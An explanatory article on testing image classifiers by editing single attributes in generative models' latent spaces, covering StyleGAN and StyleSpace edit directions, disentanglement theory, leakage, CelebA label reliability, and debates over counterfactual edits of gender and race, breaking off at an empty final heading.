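# Testing image classifiers by editing named attributes in disentangled latent spaces

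## How a generative model edits one attribute of an image

Attribute editing tests image classifiers, which are trained models that give a picture a score for each class they cover. An attribute is any property of an image that a person can name, such as a smile or blond hair. A generative model, a program trained to produce realistic images, makes a face and then makes it again with a smile or with blond hair. The two pictures differ, as nearly as possible, in one way, and the tester compares the classifier's outputs on them. The usual test instead counts a classifier's mistakes on photographs that people have labelled. This gives an error rate but seldom shows why the mistakes happen, because any two photographs differ in hundreds of ways at once.

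The reasoning behind editing a single attribute predates generative models. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) illustrates it with a hiring study in which faculty members received identical résumés for a lab manager's job, some under the name John and some under Jennifer, and favoured the man. Since the résumés differed only in the name, only the name could explain the gap. The visual equivalent is a counterfactual image, an edited copy that shows what the classifier would output if some property had been different. Changing one property of a face while leaving the rest alone is technically much harder than changing a name on a résumé.

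### The classifier and its decision boundary

Take a detector for eyeglasses, the running example of Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, which presents a testing tool named Detect. The detector takes an image x and computes one raw number, the logit f(x). A positive logit means eyeglasses, a negative one no eyeglasses. A standard formula, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, apply to face attributes, turns the logit into a probability:

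p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

A logit of 3 gives a probability of about 0.95, a logit of −1 gives about 0.27, and a logit of 0 gives 0.5. The images with a logit of 0 form the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other. A model with many classes computes a logit for each and predicts the class with the largest, so its decision boundaries are where the two largest logits are equal.

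Testers often work with the logit because the probability hardly changes near certainty. When the logit falls from 9 to 6, a third of the way to the decision boundary, the probability drops by only about 0.002.

One of the detectors in Chen and colleagues' experiments answered correctly on 99.70% of its test images, but its answers might still depend partly on eyebrows or sunlight. Either would then be a spurious feature, which is a property that does not bear on the correct label but changes the classifier's answer.

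### Generators and latent codes

A generator is a function G that turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The latent space is the set of all such lists. A small change to z usually makes a small change to the image, and the result still tends to look like a photograph, whereas an image whose pixels are changed arbitrarily may not.

Three families of generative model matter for testing. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder trains an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, together with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code, so it has a built-in way to find the code for a real image. A diffusion model trains on images to which random noise has been gradually added, and it generates an image by starting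 from noise and removing it step by step.

Chen and colleagues think variational autoencoders produce images too blurry for good tests, and ordinary GANs are too prone to mixing attributes in latent space. They think diffusion models produce fine images but need a lot of computation and lack cleanly separated controls. They choose StyleGAN, a GAN with a specialized architecture. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, choose diffusion because they think GANs and autoencoders lack the capacity for complex images. The two papers share two authors, so the different choices probably reflect different purposes more than a disagreement. StyleGAN's controls are a strong reason to use it for centred portraits, but a weaker one for scenes that vary widely.

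### Inside StyleGAN

In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Karras, Laine and Aila split the generator into two networks. An eight-layer mapping network converts the random code z, a list of 512 numbers, into another list w of the same length. A synthesis network then builds the image under the control of w.

Mapping z to w first makes editing easier, because the edits described below follow straight lines. Codes in Z follow a fixed random distribution, and the images they produce have to match the training data in frequency. If the training set contains no long-haired men, Z can have no region for them, so the paths along which hair length or masculinity varies must bend to avoid that combination. W does not have to follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can straighten those paths.

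The synthesis network starts from the same learned block of numbers every time and passes it through 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024 pixels. Each layer holds a stack of feature maps, or channels: grids of numbers that record where some visual pattern occurs. At every layer a learned linear formula converts w into "styles", and the styles adjust the maps:

new map = scale × (map − its mean) / its standard deviation + shift

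The next layer normalises its feature maps again, which removes the previous scale and shift. Each style therefore controls one step in generating the image and affects only that step's level of detail.

StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, keeps a single scaling number for each channel. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) treats all these numbers together as a separate latent space, called StyleSpace or S.

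| Space | Numbers per image | What one number affects |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | everything, by way of the mapping network |
| W | 512 | every layer |
| W+ (a separate w for each layer) | 9,216 | one layer |
| S | 9,088 | one channel of one layer |

Of the 9,088 channels in S, 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the steps that convert those maps into colour. Wu and colleagues found single channels that control very specific attributes, with separate ones for whether an ear is visible, for its shape and for the presence of an earring. They also measured disentanglement, the degree to which each control changes one attribute and no other, and found that S was better disentangled than W.

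Different layers control features at different scales. Karras and colleagues showed this by generating a face from the styles of two others, A and B. When the coarse layers (4×4 and 8×8) used B's style, the result had B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses but kept A's colours. The middle layers controlled smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The fine layers, from 64×64 up, controlled mainly the colour scheme and small-scale texture.

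Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, measured how attributes are divided among layers by applying an eyeglasses edit to a few layers at a time and rescoring the faces with a separate attribute predictor. Editing every layer raised the eyeglasses score by 0.41. Editing only layers 0–1 raised it by 0.23, layers 2–3 by 0.28 and layers 4–5 by 0.01, while editing later layers had no effect. The early layers that control face shape therefore also control eyeglasses. The finest layers appear to affect none of the attributes measured, but only because Shen and colleagues had no predictor for skin colour or background, which those layers do change.

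### Finding the direction for one attribute

The basic edit is an addition:

z′ = z + λd

Here d is the edit direction, a direction in latent space along which one attribute grows or shrinks, and λ is the step size. A positive λ adds the attribute and a negative one removes it. The formula also works with w or s in place of z.

To find the direction d, a tester needs images with and without the attribute. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) audited a smile classifier. They trained a linear classifier to separate 800 latent codes for images with the attribute from 800 for images without it. The boundary between the two groups is flat, and d is the direction perpendicular to it. The linear classifier is used only to find d and is separate from the classifier being tested.

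Shen and colleagues explain why the edit moves the code at a right angle to the flat boundary. They assume that the amount of an attribute in an image is proportional to the code's signed distance from the boundary, that is, to k(d·z), where k is a constant and d has length one. After the edit the amount is k(d·z) + kλ, so the attribute increases linearly with λ. To test the assumption, they generated 500,000 faces, scored them with an attribute predictor, and fitted a boundary for each attribute to faces from the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores. With an older GAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the high- and low-scoring faces held back from fitting, and over 75% of all the remaining, more ambiguous faces. A flat boundary is therefore a usable approximation, but a rougher one for ambiguous faces.

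The difference-of-means method is simpler still. It averages the codes of images that have the attribute, subtracts the average of a comparison group, and uses the result as d. Wu and colleagues adapt this method to S. They take 10 to 30 example images and compute how far each channel's value lies from the average over all generated images, in units of that channel's usual spread. They then rank the channels by the mean of this deviation divided by its variation among the examples. A channel ranks high if it is unusual in the same way in every example, and d then consists of that channel alone. In trials with sideburns, smiles and grey hair, a correct channel ranked among the top five more than 92% of the time with 20 examples, when they searched only channels active in the relevant part of the face.

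Either method picks up whatever distinguishes the two groups of images, including attributes the tester didn't mean to edit. Older people in the training data wear eyeglasses more often, and Shen and colleagues found that adding eyeglasses also raised the age score considerably. This unwanted change is called leakage. To reduce it, testers can balance the groups, as Denton and colleagues did by putting the same number of smiling faces in each. They can also subtract the part of the eyeglasses direction d₁ that points along the age direction d₂, which leaves d₁ − (d₁·d₂)d₂. Both precautions cover only the attributes the tester thought to list.

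*High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) notes that a small step barely changes the attribute, while a large one tends to change who the person is. Shen and colleagues' geometry helps explain why large steps do this. Among random codes of 512 numbers, fewer than one in a million lies more than five units from a given boundary, so a large step ends in a region from which the generator produced almost no images during training.

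### The test, step by step

With a direction in hand, the test has four steps.

1. Obtain a starting image, either by drawing a random code and generating a face or by inverting a real photograph, which means finding a code that reproduces it.
2. Add λd to the code and generate the edited image, keeping everything else fixed, including the random noise that StyleGAN uses for details such as the placement of single hairs.
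3. Run the classifier under test on both images.
4. Compare the two logits, and note whether the answer crossed the decision boundary.

The weakest step in testing on real photographs is inversion, which means finding a latent code that reproduces the photograph. Shen and colleagues needed about three minutes per image to find a code by optimisation and less than a tenth of a second with a trained encoder, but optimisation preserved the person's identity better. Wu and colleagues found another trade-off. Searching in S reproduced the photograph most accurately but gave the least natural edits, and searching in W did the reverse.

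Denton and colleagues average the change in the classifier's score over many images, E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))], where f is now a probability. This average can be near zero even when the edit changes the scores, because rises on some faces can cancel falls on others. Their claim that it will be near zero only if the classifier is unaffected by the edit is therefore too strong. Their separate counts of switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" and back guard against this problem.

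### CelebA and the prevalence of faces

Most of these experiments use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Liu and colleagues released with their work on face attributes. It has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and each image has 40 true-or-false labels, such as smiling, eyeglasses, blond hair and pointy nose. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists its uses, which include fair classification, bias discovery and data generation.

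Most of this literature studies faces, partly for convenience. Finding an edit direction requires labelled attributes, CelebA labels 40 of them across many images, and good face generators were available early. Faces also matter because facial analysis is used in border control, policing and hiring, as Denton and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues also test classifiers of dogs and cars, but there is much more evidence from faces, and it may not carry over to less orderly images.

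Some of CelebA's labels are unreliable. *Fairness GAN* (2018) traces them to 50 paid participants aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, which matters for labels like "attractive" or "young". In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) asked two people to label 1,000 of the images independently. The two disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images, all with the glasses pushed up onto the head, and about high cheekbones on 512, which is no better than chance. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement. Even among those 12, CelebA's own labels can be poor. In the sample, 43.4% of the "bald" labels were wrong, against 3% for eyeglasses, so eyeglasses are close to a best case. Denton and colleagues used CelebA for the classifier, the generator and the edit directions, so one labelling mistake can enter a test more than once.

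### What a changed prediction can mean

Suppose the detector gives a face with eyeglasses a logit of 4, and an edit to the eyebrows lowers it to −1. If the glasses are still clearly visible, the detector is wrong. Weissl and colleagues use the word "failure" only for this case, in which the prediction changes but the true label does not. The edit may instead have thinned the frames until they disappeared, which changes the true label and makes the negative prediction correct. Or the generator may have added an artefact, such as a smear across the eyes that no camera would produce, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the detector behaves on photographs.

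Telling these cases apart requires checking label validity, which means that people would give an edited image the label the test assumes. Denton and colleagues checked the edited faces themselves to confirm that the mouths had not changed, and left a larger study with human judges for later. Chen and colleagues use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to decide whether a channel affects the eyeglasses. If it does not, Detect keeps the original label on the assumption that it still applies.

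Testers can find a real classifier error but misidentify the attribute that caused it. Denton and colleagues noticed that their heavy-makeup edit often also changed the hair. If the smile classifier changes its prediction while the mouth stays the same, it has made a mistake, but the cause could be the hair rather than the makeup.

### Control and breadth

Control is how precisely a method can set in advance what changes in the image and what stays the same. Breadth is how many different failure modes it can find, where a failure mode is a group of errors with one describable cause. Increasing one often reduces the other. Detect changes one channel of S at a time. Mimicry, an earlier tool that Chen and colleagues use for comparison, blends whole W codes from images of different classes, so pose, light and expression may all change together. A detector that fails only when the sun is low and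 the head is turned could pass every test that changes just one of these in an ordinary portrait. Mimicry might find this failure, but the tester would then have to work out which of the changes caused it.

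## When an edit isolates one cause: the theory

If a detector's logit falls after an eyeglasses edit, the tester can conclude that the eyeglasses caused the fall only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the detector. Theoretical work on disentanglement has defined this condition precisely and shown when training a generator can guarantee it.

### Disentanglement in two parts

Suppose that a few underlying factors, such as size, shape and colour, fully determine an image, and that an ideal measuring device e can read all of them from the picture. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split disentanglement into two properties of a control zᵢ that should govern factor i. The control is restrictive if changing it alone leaves every other factor as it was. It is consistent if factor i stays fixed whenever zᵢ does, whatever the other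 controls do. With z₋ᵢ for the other controls, e₋ᵢ for the readings of the other factors, and a prime for a second random draw, the two conditions are:

restrictive: E‖e₋ᵢ(G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)) − e₋ᵢ(G(zᵢ′, z₋ᵢ))‖² = 0

consistent: E‖eᵢ(G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)) − eᵢ(G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ′))‖² = 0

A control disentangles its factor if it is both consistent and restrictive. Neither property implies the other. A size control that also shifts the colour can be consistent, but it is not restrictive. If a control changes only size but a second control changes size too, the first is restrictive but not consistent. An attribute test depends most on restrictiveness, because leakage is a failure of that property.

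### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled images alone. Their theorem concerns images generated from two or more independent factors z. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z, but f(z) has the same probability distribution as z. A generator with f(z) as its controls can therefore produce the same images, equally often, as a generator with z as its controls. A method that learns only from the images cannot distinguish the two generators. Any controls it finds that are disentangled with respect to one are entangled with respect to the other.

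The simplest case has two factors, smile s and age a, which are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s + a)/√2, v = (a − s)/√2

The cloud looks the same as before, and u and v are again independent with the same bell curves, so the collection of images gives no reason to prefer s and a to u and v. But raising u by 1 raises both smile and age by about 0.71.

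For factors that do not follow bell curves, the proof adds a conversion before and after the rotation or reflection. The first conversion replaces each factor's value with its percentile, and then the percentile with the matching value on a bell curve. The rotation or reflection mixes all the factors, and the reverse conversion restores their original distributions. Both conversions treat each factor separately, so only the middle step mixes them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, so collecting more images does not help.

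The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but real images may have some structure that a training method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets, with six settings and 50 random seeds for each method. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels. The data sets were mostly simple rendered objects, so these results are only indirect evidence about photographs.

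StyleGAN does not contradict the theory, even though Wu and colleagues found single channels of StyleSpace that control single attributes, and nobody had trained the generator to have them. The architecture seems to favour such channels without guaranteeing them, and the testers still needed example images to learn which channel controlled which attribute.

### Labels and assumptions that help

One solution is to add information. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) distinguishes two common situations: full labels for a few images, or weaker hints for the whole data set. Shu and colleagues worked out what several kinds of information guarantee when a trained generator matches the data.

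| Information about one attribute | What it guarantees for that attribute's control |
|---|---|
| Labels | consistency |
| Pairs of images that share its value | consistency |
| Pairs ranked by how much of it they show | consistency |
| Pairs that differ in nothing else | restrictiveness |

Labels for makeup therefore do not guarantee that the makeup control changes only makeup. Suppose one control switches makeup on and off, and a second sets the expression from −1 for a frown to +1 for a smile, with both equally common. Suppose also that the generator reverses the second control whenever makeup is on. The generated images still match the labelled data perfectly, because smiles and frowns remain equally common among faces with makeup, but adding makeup to a smiling face makes it frown.

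In practice, labels often do better than the theory guarantees. Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models trained on rendered shapes, even though each model's training targeted only one of them. They attribute the correlation to the models' built-in tendencies and suspect that it has misled researchers into thinking labels are sufficient. Testers also use labels to find the edit directions described in the previous section, so those directions have the same weakness.

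Pairs of images that differ in only one attribute would be ideal, but they are hard to photograph. Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) that pairs differing in some of their factors are enough, even if nobody knows which factors changed. The number of changed factors must be known, and the set of shared factors must vary enough from pair to pair to single out each factor. The learned model then recovers every factor, except for the order of the controls and the scale of each. Neighbouring video frames are a natural source of such pairs, since usually only a few things change between them. Differences between time periods can also identify the factors if their distributions change over time, an approach that *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) attributes to Hyvärinen and colleagues.

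The other way out is to assume more about how images arise. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, need no labels at all, but they make two main assumptions. Treat an image as a point with one coordinate per pixel. The first assumption is that small changes in two different factors always move this point in directions at right angles to each other:

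(∂G/∂zᵢ) · (∂G/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j

The second is that every combination of factor values is possible. (A further technical condition excludes structure that appears only when several factors change together.)

Each of the two assumptions rules out a different version of the theorem's construction. If smile and age each range from 0 to 1 and every combination can occur, the possible faces fill a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the square a diamond, in which an extreme value of u leaves almost no room for v to vary, so u and v fail the second assumption. The full construction, with its conversions, keeps the square by bending the axes, but bent axes generally do not meet at the right angles that the first assumption requires.

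Simon and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Models trained to keep the right angles often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while models without that constraint failed. On pictures of simple rendered objects, they removed the part of a variational autoencoder that encourages right angles, and one disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18. They present their result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but the theorem still holds because their result relies on added assumptions. It is doubtful that faces satisfy those assumptions. Baldness and long hair do not combine freely, and nothing ensures that eyeglasses and eyebrows, which occupy neighbouring and sometimes the same pixels, change the image in directions at right angles to each other.

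### How leakage distorts a measurement

The following example is invented. A smile classifier computes

logit = 2.0 × smile + 0.1 × makeup

The tester's makeup direction adds one unit of makeup per step but also 0.3 units of smile. The audit therefore measures an effect of 0.1 + 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.7, seven times the true makeup effect of 0.1. The extra 0.6 is correct behavior, since a smile classifier should respond to a broader smile. Leakage can also hide a real effect. If each step instead reduced the smile by 0.05 units, the audit would measure 0.1 − 2.0 × 0.05 = 0 and miss the effect of makeup.

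Denton and colleagues acknowledge that a large measured effect does not by itself show whether the classifier responds to the edited attribute or to leakage, meaning other features that the edit also changed.

Projection, the subtraction of one direction from another described in the previous section, repairs the example. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, call it conditional manipulation. Write each direction as a pair (smile, makeup). The learned makeup direction is d = (0.3, 1) and the smile direction is n = (1, 0). The subtraction gives

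(0.3, 1) − 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The new direction changes only makeup, and the audit measures 0.1.

The repair depends on having the right smile direction. Suppose the tester's estimate is slightly off, at (0.96, 0.28) instead of (1, 0). The projected direction is then about (−0.25, 0.84), which reduces the smile while adding makeup. The audit result is now about −0.41, so the tester concludes that makeup lowers the smile score, when it actually raises it.

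Leakage into attributes that nobody named also remains. Suppose the original direction lengthens the hair by 0.5 units per step as well, and the classifier has a weight of 0.4 on hair length. After the tester removes the smile component correctly, the audit measures 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, still three times the true effect. In general,

measured effect = true effect + sum of (weight × leakage) over all other attributes

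Projection sets to zero only the terms of the sum for which the tester has a direction. In a 512-dimensional latent space, projecting out ten named attributes constrains at most ten dimensions, so the edit can still move freely in at least 502. A small result after projection may therefore seem to isolate one cause even when unnamed attributes contribute to it.

### Combinations that single edits miss

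Editing one attribute at a time leaves most combinations of changes untested, even if each edit is perfectly isolated. Ten binary attributes allow 10 single changes but 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of one or more changes. CelebA's 40 attributes allow 780 pairs of changes and about 1.1 trillion combinations in total.

In another invented example, a classifier labels a face correctly with a logit of 2.0, which is also its margin, or distance to the decision boundary. Two edits to different attributes each lower the logit by 1.5. Either edit alone leaves the logit at 0.5, so the label changes only when both are applied and the logit falls to −1.0. A tester who tried each edit separately and counted only changed labels would pass this classifier on both attributes.

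A tester who records logits could predict the joint failure from the single edits, because their separate reductions add up to more than the margin. If effects always added, ten measurements would be enough to predict all 1,023 combinations. Prediction is harder when edits interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum. If each edit alone lowers the margin by 0.1 but the two together lower it by 2.5, a tester could not predict the larger drop from the single edits. If only pairs interact, testing the 10 single edits and 45 pairs is still enough, 55 tests in all. Whether real classifiers are this simple has to be tested, and Denton and colleagues left the interactions between attributes to future work.

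They did find that their smile classifier was more sensitive to the edits on faces it was already unsure about, those with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. The number of flips therefore depends on which faces the tester starts with, as well as on how strongly the classifier responds to the attribute.

### What a flip proves, and what no flip proves

A single valid flip, in which the classifier's prediction changes but the true label still holds and the image looks real, proves that a failure exists. If the edit also changed other attributes, the failure is still real, but its cause is in doubt. To show that the error matters in practice, the tester also needs to know how often such faces occur.

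The absence of a flip proves much less, because it applies only to the attributes, step sizes and images tested. If an edit flips none of 300 randomly generated faces, the true flip rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, which could still mean nearly 10,000 errors in a million such images. This bound covers only that edit, at that strength, on the kinds of face that the generator produces. A larger step, a second edit on top of the first or a different population of faces could each give a different result.

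### What the generator's training data lacked

If a GAN's training set contains no surgical masks, its discriminator can recognise any masked face as a fake, so training pushes the generator away from producing one. No latent code then produces a realistic masked face, so no edit direction can lead to one. The classifier may fail badly on masked faces, but this test will not reveal it.

The problem is worst when the classifier and the generator share their training data, as in Denton and colleagues' audit. Classifiers tend to fail on the kinds of images missing from their training data, and a generator trained on the same data cannot produce those images. Denton and colleagues propose training the generator on a larger and more varied set of faces than the classifier was trained on.

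A generator can recombine what it has learned to produce images that are rare, but not absent, in its training data. Shen and colleagues found that their generator could turn faces to a profile view and put eyeglasses on many of them, although its training set had few examples of either. This is an advantage over labelled photographs, because an ordinary test set has too few such combinations to measure. But the further an edit moves from common images, the less training the generator has had in making the result realistic, so a flip in the classifier's prediction on such an image needs closer inspection.

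### Attributes that are bundles of traits

For eyeglasses, "all else equal" clearly means the same face in the same light, with and without the glasses. The phrase is harder to define for age. When Denton and colleagues edited the attribute "young", hair colour and baldness often changed, and they considered this appropriate because both are part of looking older. When their makeup edit changed the hair, they treated it as a flaw. Whether a change in hair is part of the attribute or leakage therefore depends on how the tester defines the attribute, and neither measurements of the image nor the generator can supply that definition. Denton and colleagues stress that their latent space does not model causes. It reflects that grey hair and age occur together, but not which causes the other.

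In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection that applies to gender. They argue that causal tests of discrimination depend on modularity, the assumption that one cause can be changed while the others stay the same. In their view, this assumption fails for social categories, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. They compare sex to religion. Believing in the Pope's infallibility and attending Sunday Mass are part of what makes someone Catholic, not effects of being Catholic, so it is confused to ask what "being Catholic" causes while holding them fixed.

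Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants were successful. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal analysis holds the department constant to isolate the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means socially, so holding the department constant removes part of what is being studied. The parallel for images is an edit from male to female that keeps hair, makeup, beard and jaw as they were, which leaves nothing to edit if those traits make up what the viewer sees as gender.

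Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a further problem about similarity. A counterfactual compares the actual case with the most similar case in which the property differs, but there is no agreed measure of similarity for race or gender, and different measures can make the same counterfactual true or false. They also argue that changing a person's race in a model while keeping everything else the same makes sense only if race is a biological trait, a view they reject. They ask testers to state what they take the category to be, whom they consulted about it, what they hold fixed and why, but they do not call for an end to counterfactual tests.

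One reply is to avoid editing such categories. Denton and colleagues refused to edit CelebA's "male" attribute and recommended editing only observable features, such as a beard. They say a beard may correlate with gender but neither constitutes it nor follows from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably dispute the claim that a beard does not constitute gender. The separation is also hard to maintain in practice. Denton and colleagues balanced "male" when fitting their directions, but the makeup edit still sometimes added or removed a beard.

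A second reply is that tests manipulate the perception or signals of a category instead of the category itself. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) traces versions of this reply to Greiner and Rubin and to Weinberger. The reply suits image classifiers, which can respond only to pixels. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no universally agreed perception of race either, so the tester still has to choose one.

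In a third reply, Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed but argue that it can still figure in causal claims. They treat race as a high-level description of many lower-level features, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, then redness causes the pecking, even though nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade. In the same way, a tester changes race by changing some of the features that constitute it, and must state which ones. A causal claim about race is sound if different ways of changing it have nearly the same effect.

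Image testers can therefore check whether different edits to the same attribute have similar effects. Suppose that three edits each change a face's apparent gender, one mainly through hair, one through makeup and one through the shape of the jaw. If they lower a smile classifier's logit by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively, the tester can reasonably report that apparent gender has an effect of about 2.0. If they lower it by 0.1, 0.4 and 5.5, the average is still 2.0, but no single edit has an effect close to that, and the tester should report the effect of changing the jaw instead. Testers must still use some judgement in choosing the edits, as Mossé and colleagues accept, but others can now challenge their choices.

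None of these objections affects the ordinary comparison of error rates between groups. Denton and colleagues' classifier missed 11.2% of the smiles on faces labelled male, compared with 5.0% on the others. Finding this gap required no edited images, but the two rates do not show which visible traits produce it.

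## Measurements of the edits: does one control change one attribute?

The theory of disentanglement assumes that every attribute can be measured perfectly from a picture. Researchers who measure real edits have to use imperfect methods, such as attribute classifiers, models that match images to text, pixel comparisons or human judgment. Some studies score a whole latent space at once, while others apply a single edit and record what else changed.

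### Scoring a whole latent space

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed the most common scores in 2018: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *DCI-ES*, by Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), describes how to calculate them. A tester collects many latent codes, records the attributes of the image that each code produces, and trains a simple model, the probe, to predict the attributes from the code. The probe gives an importance Rᵢⱼ for every control i and attribute j, which measures how much the prediction of j relies on i. If the probe is a linear formula, the importance is the size of the weight (*Measuring Disentanglement*, 2020). The importances for each attribute add up to 1.

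For the disentanglement score, divide each control's importances by their total to get shares Pᵢⱼ. With K attributes, the control's score is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A control's score is 1 if the control matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average weighted toward the controls the probe relies on most. Completeness applies the same formula to each attribute instead of each control, and equals 1 when each attribute depends on a single control. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

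With 31 attributes, a control that matters equally for two of them scores 0.80, for five 0.53, and for ten 0.33. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) points out a flaw in the formula, which heavily penalises small effects spread evenly over many attributes. For example, a control with 80% of its importance on one attribute and the rest spread evenly over the other 30 scores only 0.66. Most testers would prefer it to the control split evenly between two attributes, which scores 0.80.

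High informativeness is weak evidence of disentanglement. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of a code that mixes all the factors linearly and evenly. A linear probe can predict every factor perfectly from it, but the code's disentanglement score is 0. It is also unclear which scores remain useful when attributes such as age and eyeglasses are correlated. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) cites one experiment in which these scores detected that two variables were entangled and most alternatives did not. The scores are still used, for example in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025).

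### The StyleSpace results

Wu and colleagues applied the scores to a StyleGAN2 generator trained on portrait photographs. They generated 500,000 faces and ran each through 40 classifiers trained on CelebA's attributes. For the main comparison, they kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common among the generated faces. They took the faces in the top and bottom 2% for each attribute, trained the probe on half of them and tested it on the other half. The comparison with W+ used a separate set of images and 25 attributes.

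| Images | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Main set | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Main set | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Separate set | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Separate set | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

W would score 0.54 if each of its controls mattered equally for about five attributes. The 0.75 for S corresponds to two or three, which is a real improvement but still far from one attribute per control.

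Part of S's advantage may come from its size, since it has far more dimensions than W. Its disentanglement score is 0.21 higher than W's but only 0.09 higher than that of W+, which is about as large as S. The comparison with W+ is also imperfect, because Wu and colleagues generated the W+ images with a different random code for each layer, which made the faces less natural. All the channels of S derive from the same 512 numbers, so many must carry overlapping information. This makes the probe's results less certain too, because a probe may rely on one channel and ignore a similar one, even though editing the ignored one would also change the image.

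More direct evidence comes from editing single channels and looking at the results. Wu and colleagues find the channel for a named attribute by ranking channels by relevance, as described earlier. If a channel is two standard deviations above average in the typical grey-haired face, and its spread among the grey-haired examples is 0.4, its relevance is 2/0.4 = 5. If the spread were 2, the relevance would be 1. For each of 26 attributes, they took 1,000 strong examples and inspected the 30 highest-ranked channels by eye.

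Wu and colleagues found at least one single-channel control for 16 of the 26 attributes, including smiling, eyeglasses, lipstick and grey hair. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel was a correct one. They found none for the other ten, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". "Young" combines several traits, of which wrinkles, eyeglasses and grey hair had separate channels. The earrings channel remained entangled with gender. The ranking also missed channels for arched and bushy eyebrows. They found those by measuring where in the picture each channel has its effect and keeping the channels that act consistently on one region.

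The results of that second method also varied with the subject of the images. In the portrait generator, 30.9% of the channels that act on feature maps had a consistent local effect, compared with 15.3% in a generator of cars and 7.8% in one of bedrooms.

### Comparing edits at equal strength

To compare edits made in different ways, Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called Attribute Dependency. They edit an image until the classifier logit for the target attribute has changed by a fixed amount, then record how far the logits for the other attributes have moved. They divide each movement by that logit's usual spread and take the average. Single channels of S gave lower values than two earlier methods, InterFaceGAN (by Shen and colleagues) and GANSpace, at every strength tested. But they compared the methods on only three attributes: gender, grey hair and lipstick.

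Fixing the edit strength is essential when measuring preservation, because an edit can score well simply by changing very little. In *Keep It Simple*, Meißner, Fröhlich and Geierhos (2023) shortened a smile direction to a fifth of its length. Every preservation score improved, but the number of images in which the smile score changed by 0.6 to 0.9 fell from 2,309 to 27.

With the strengths matched, their results favour S less than Wu and colleagues' do. Moving their own search method from W to S reduced the average change in other attributes from 0.185 to 0.164 for smiling, and from 0.296 to 0.238 for hair colour. But StyleMC, another method that works in S, changed other attributes by 0.262 when editing smiles, more than any of the methods they tried in W. A good direction in W can therefore change other attributes less than a poor one in S.

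### When the judge is entangled

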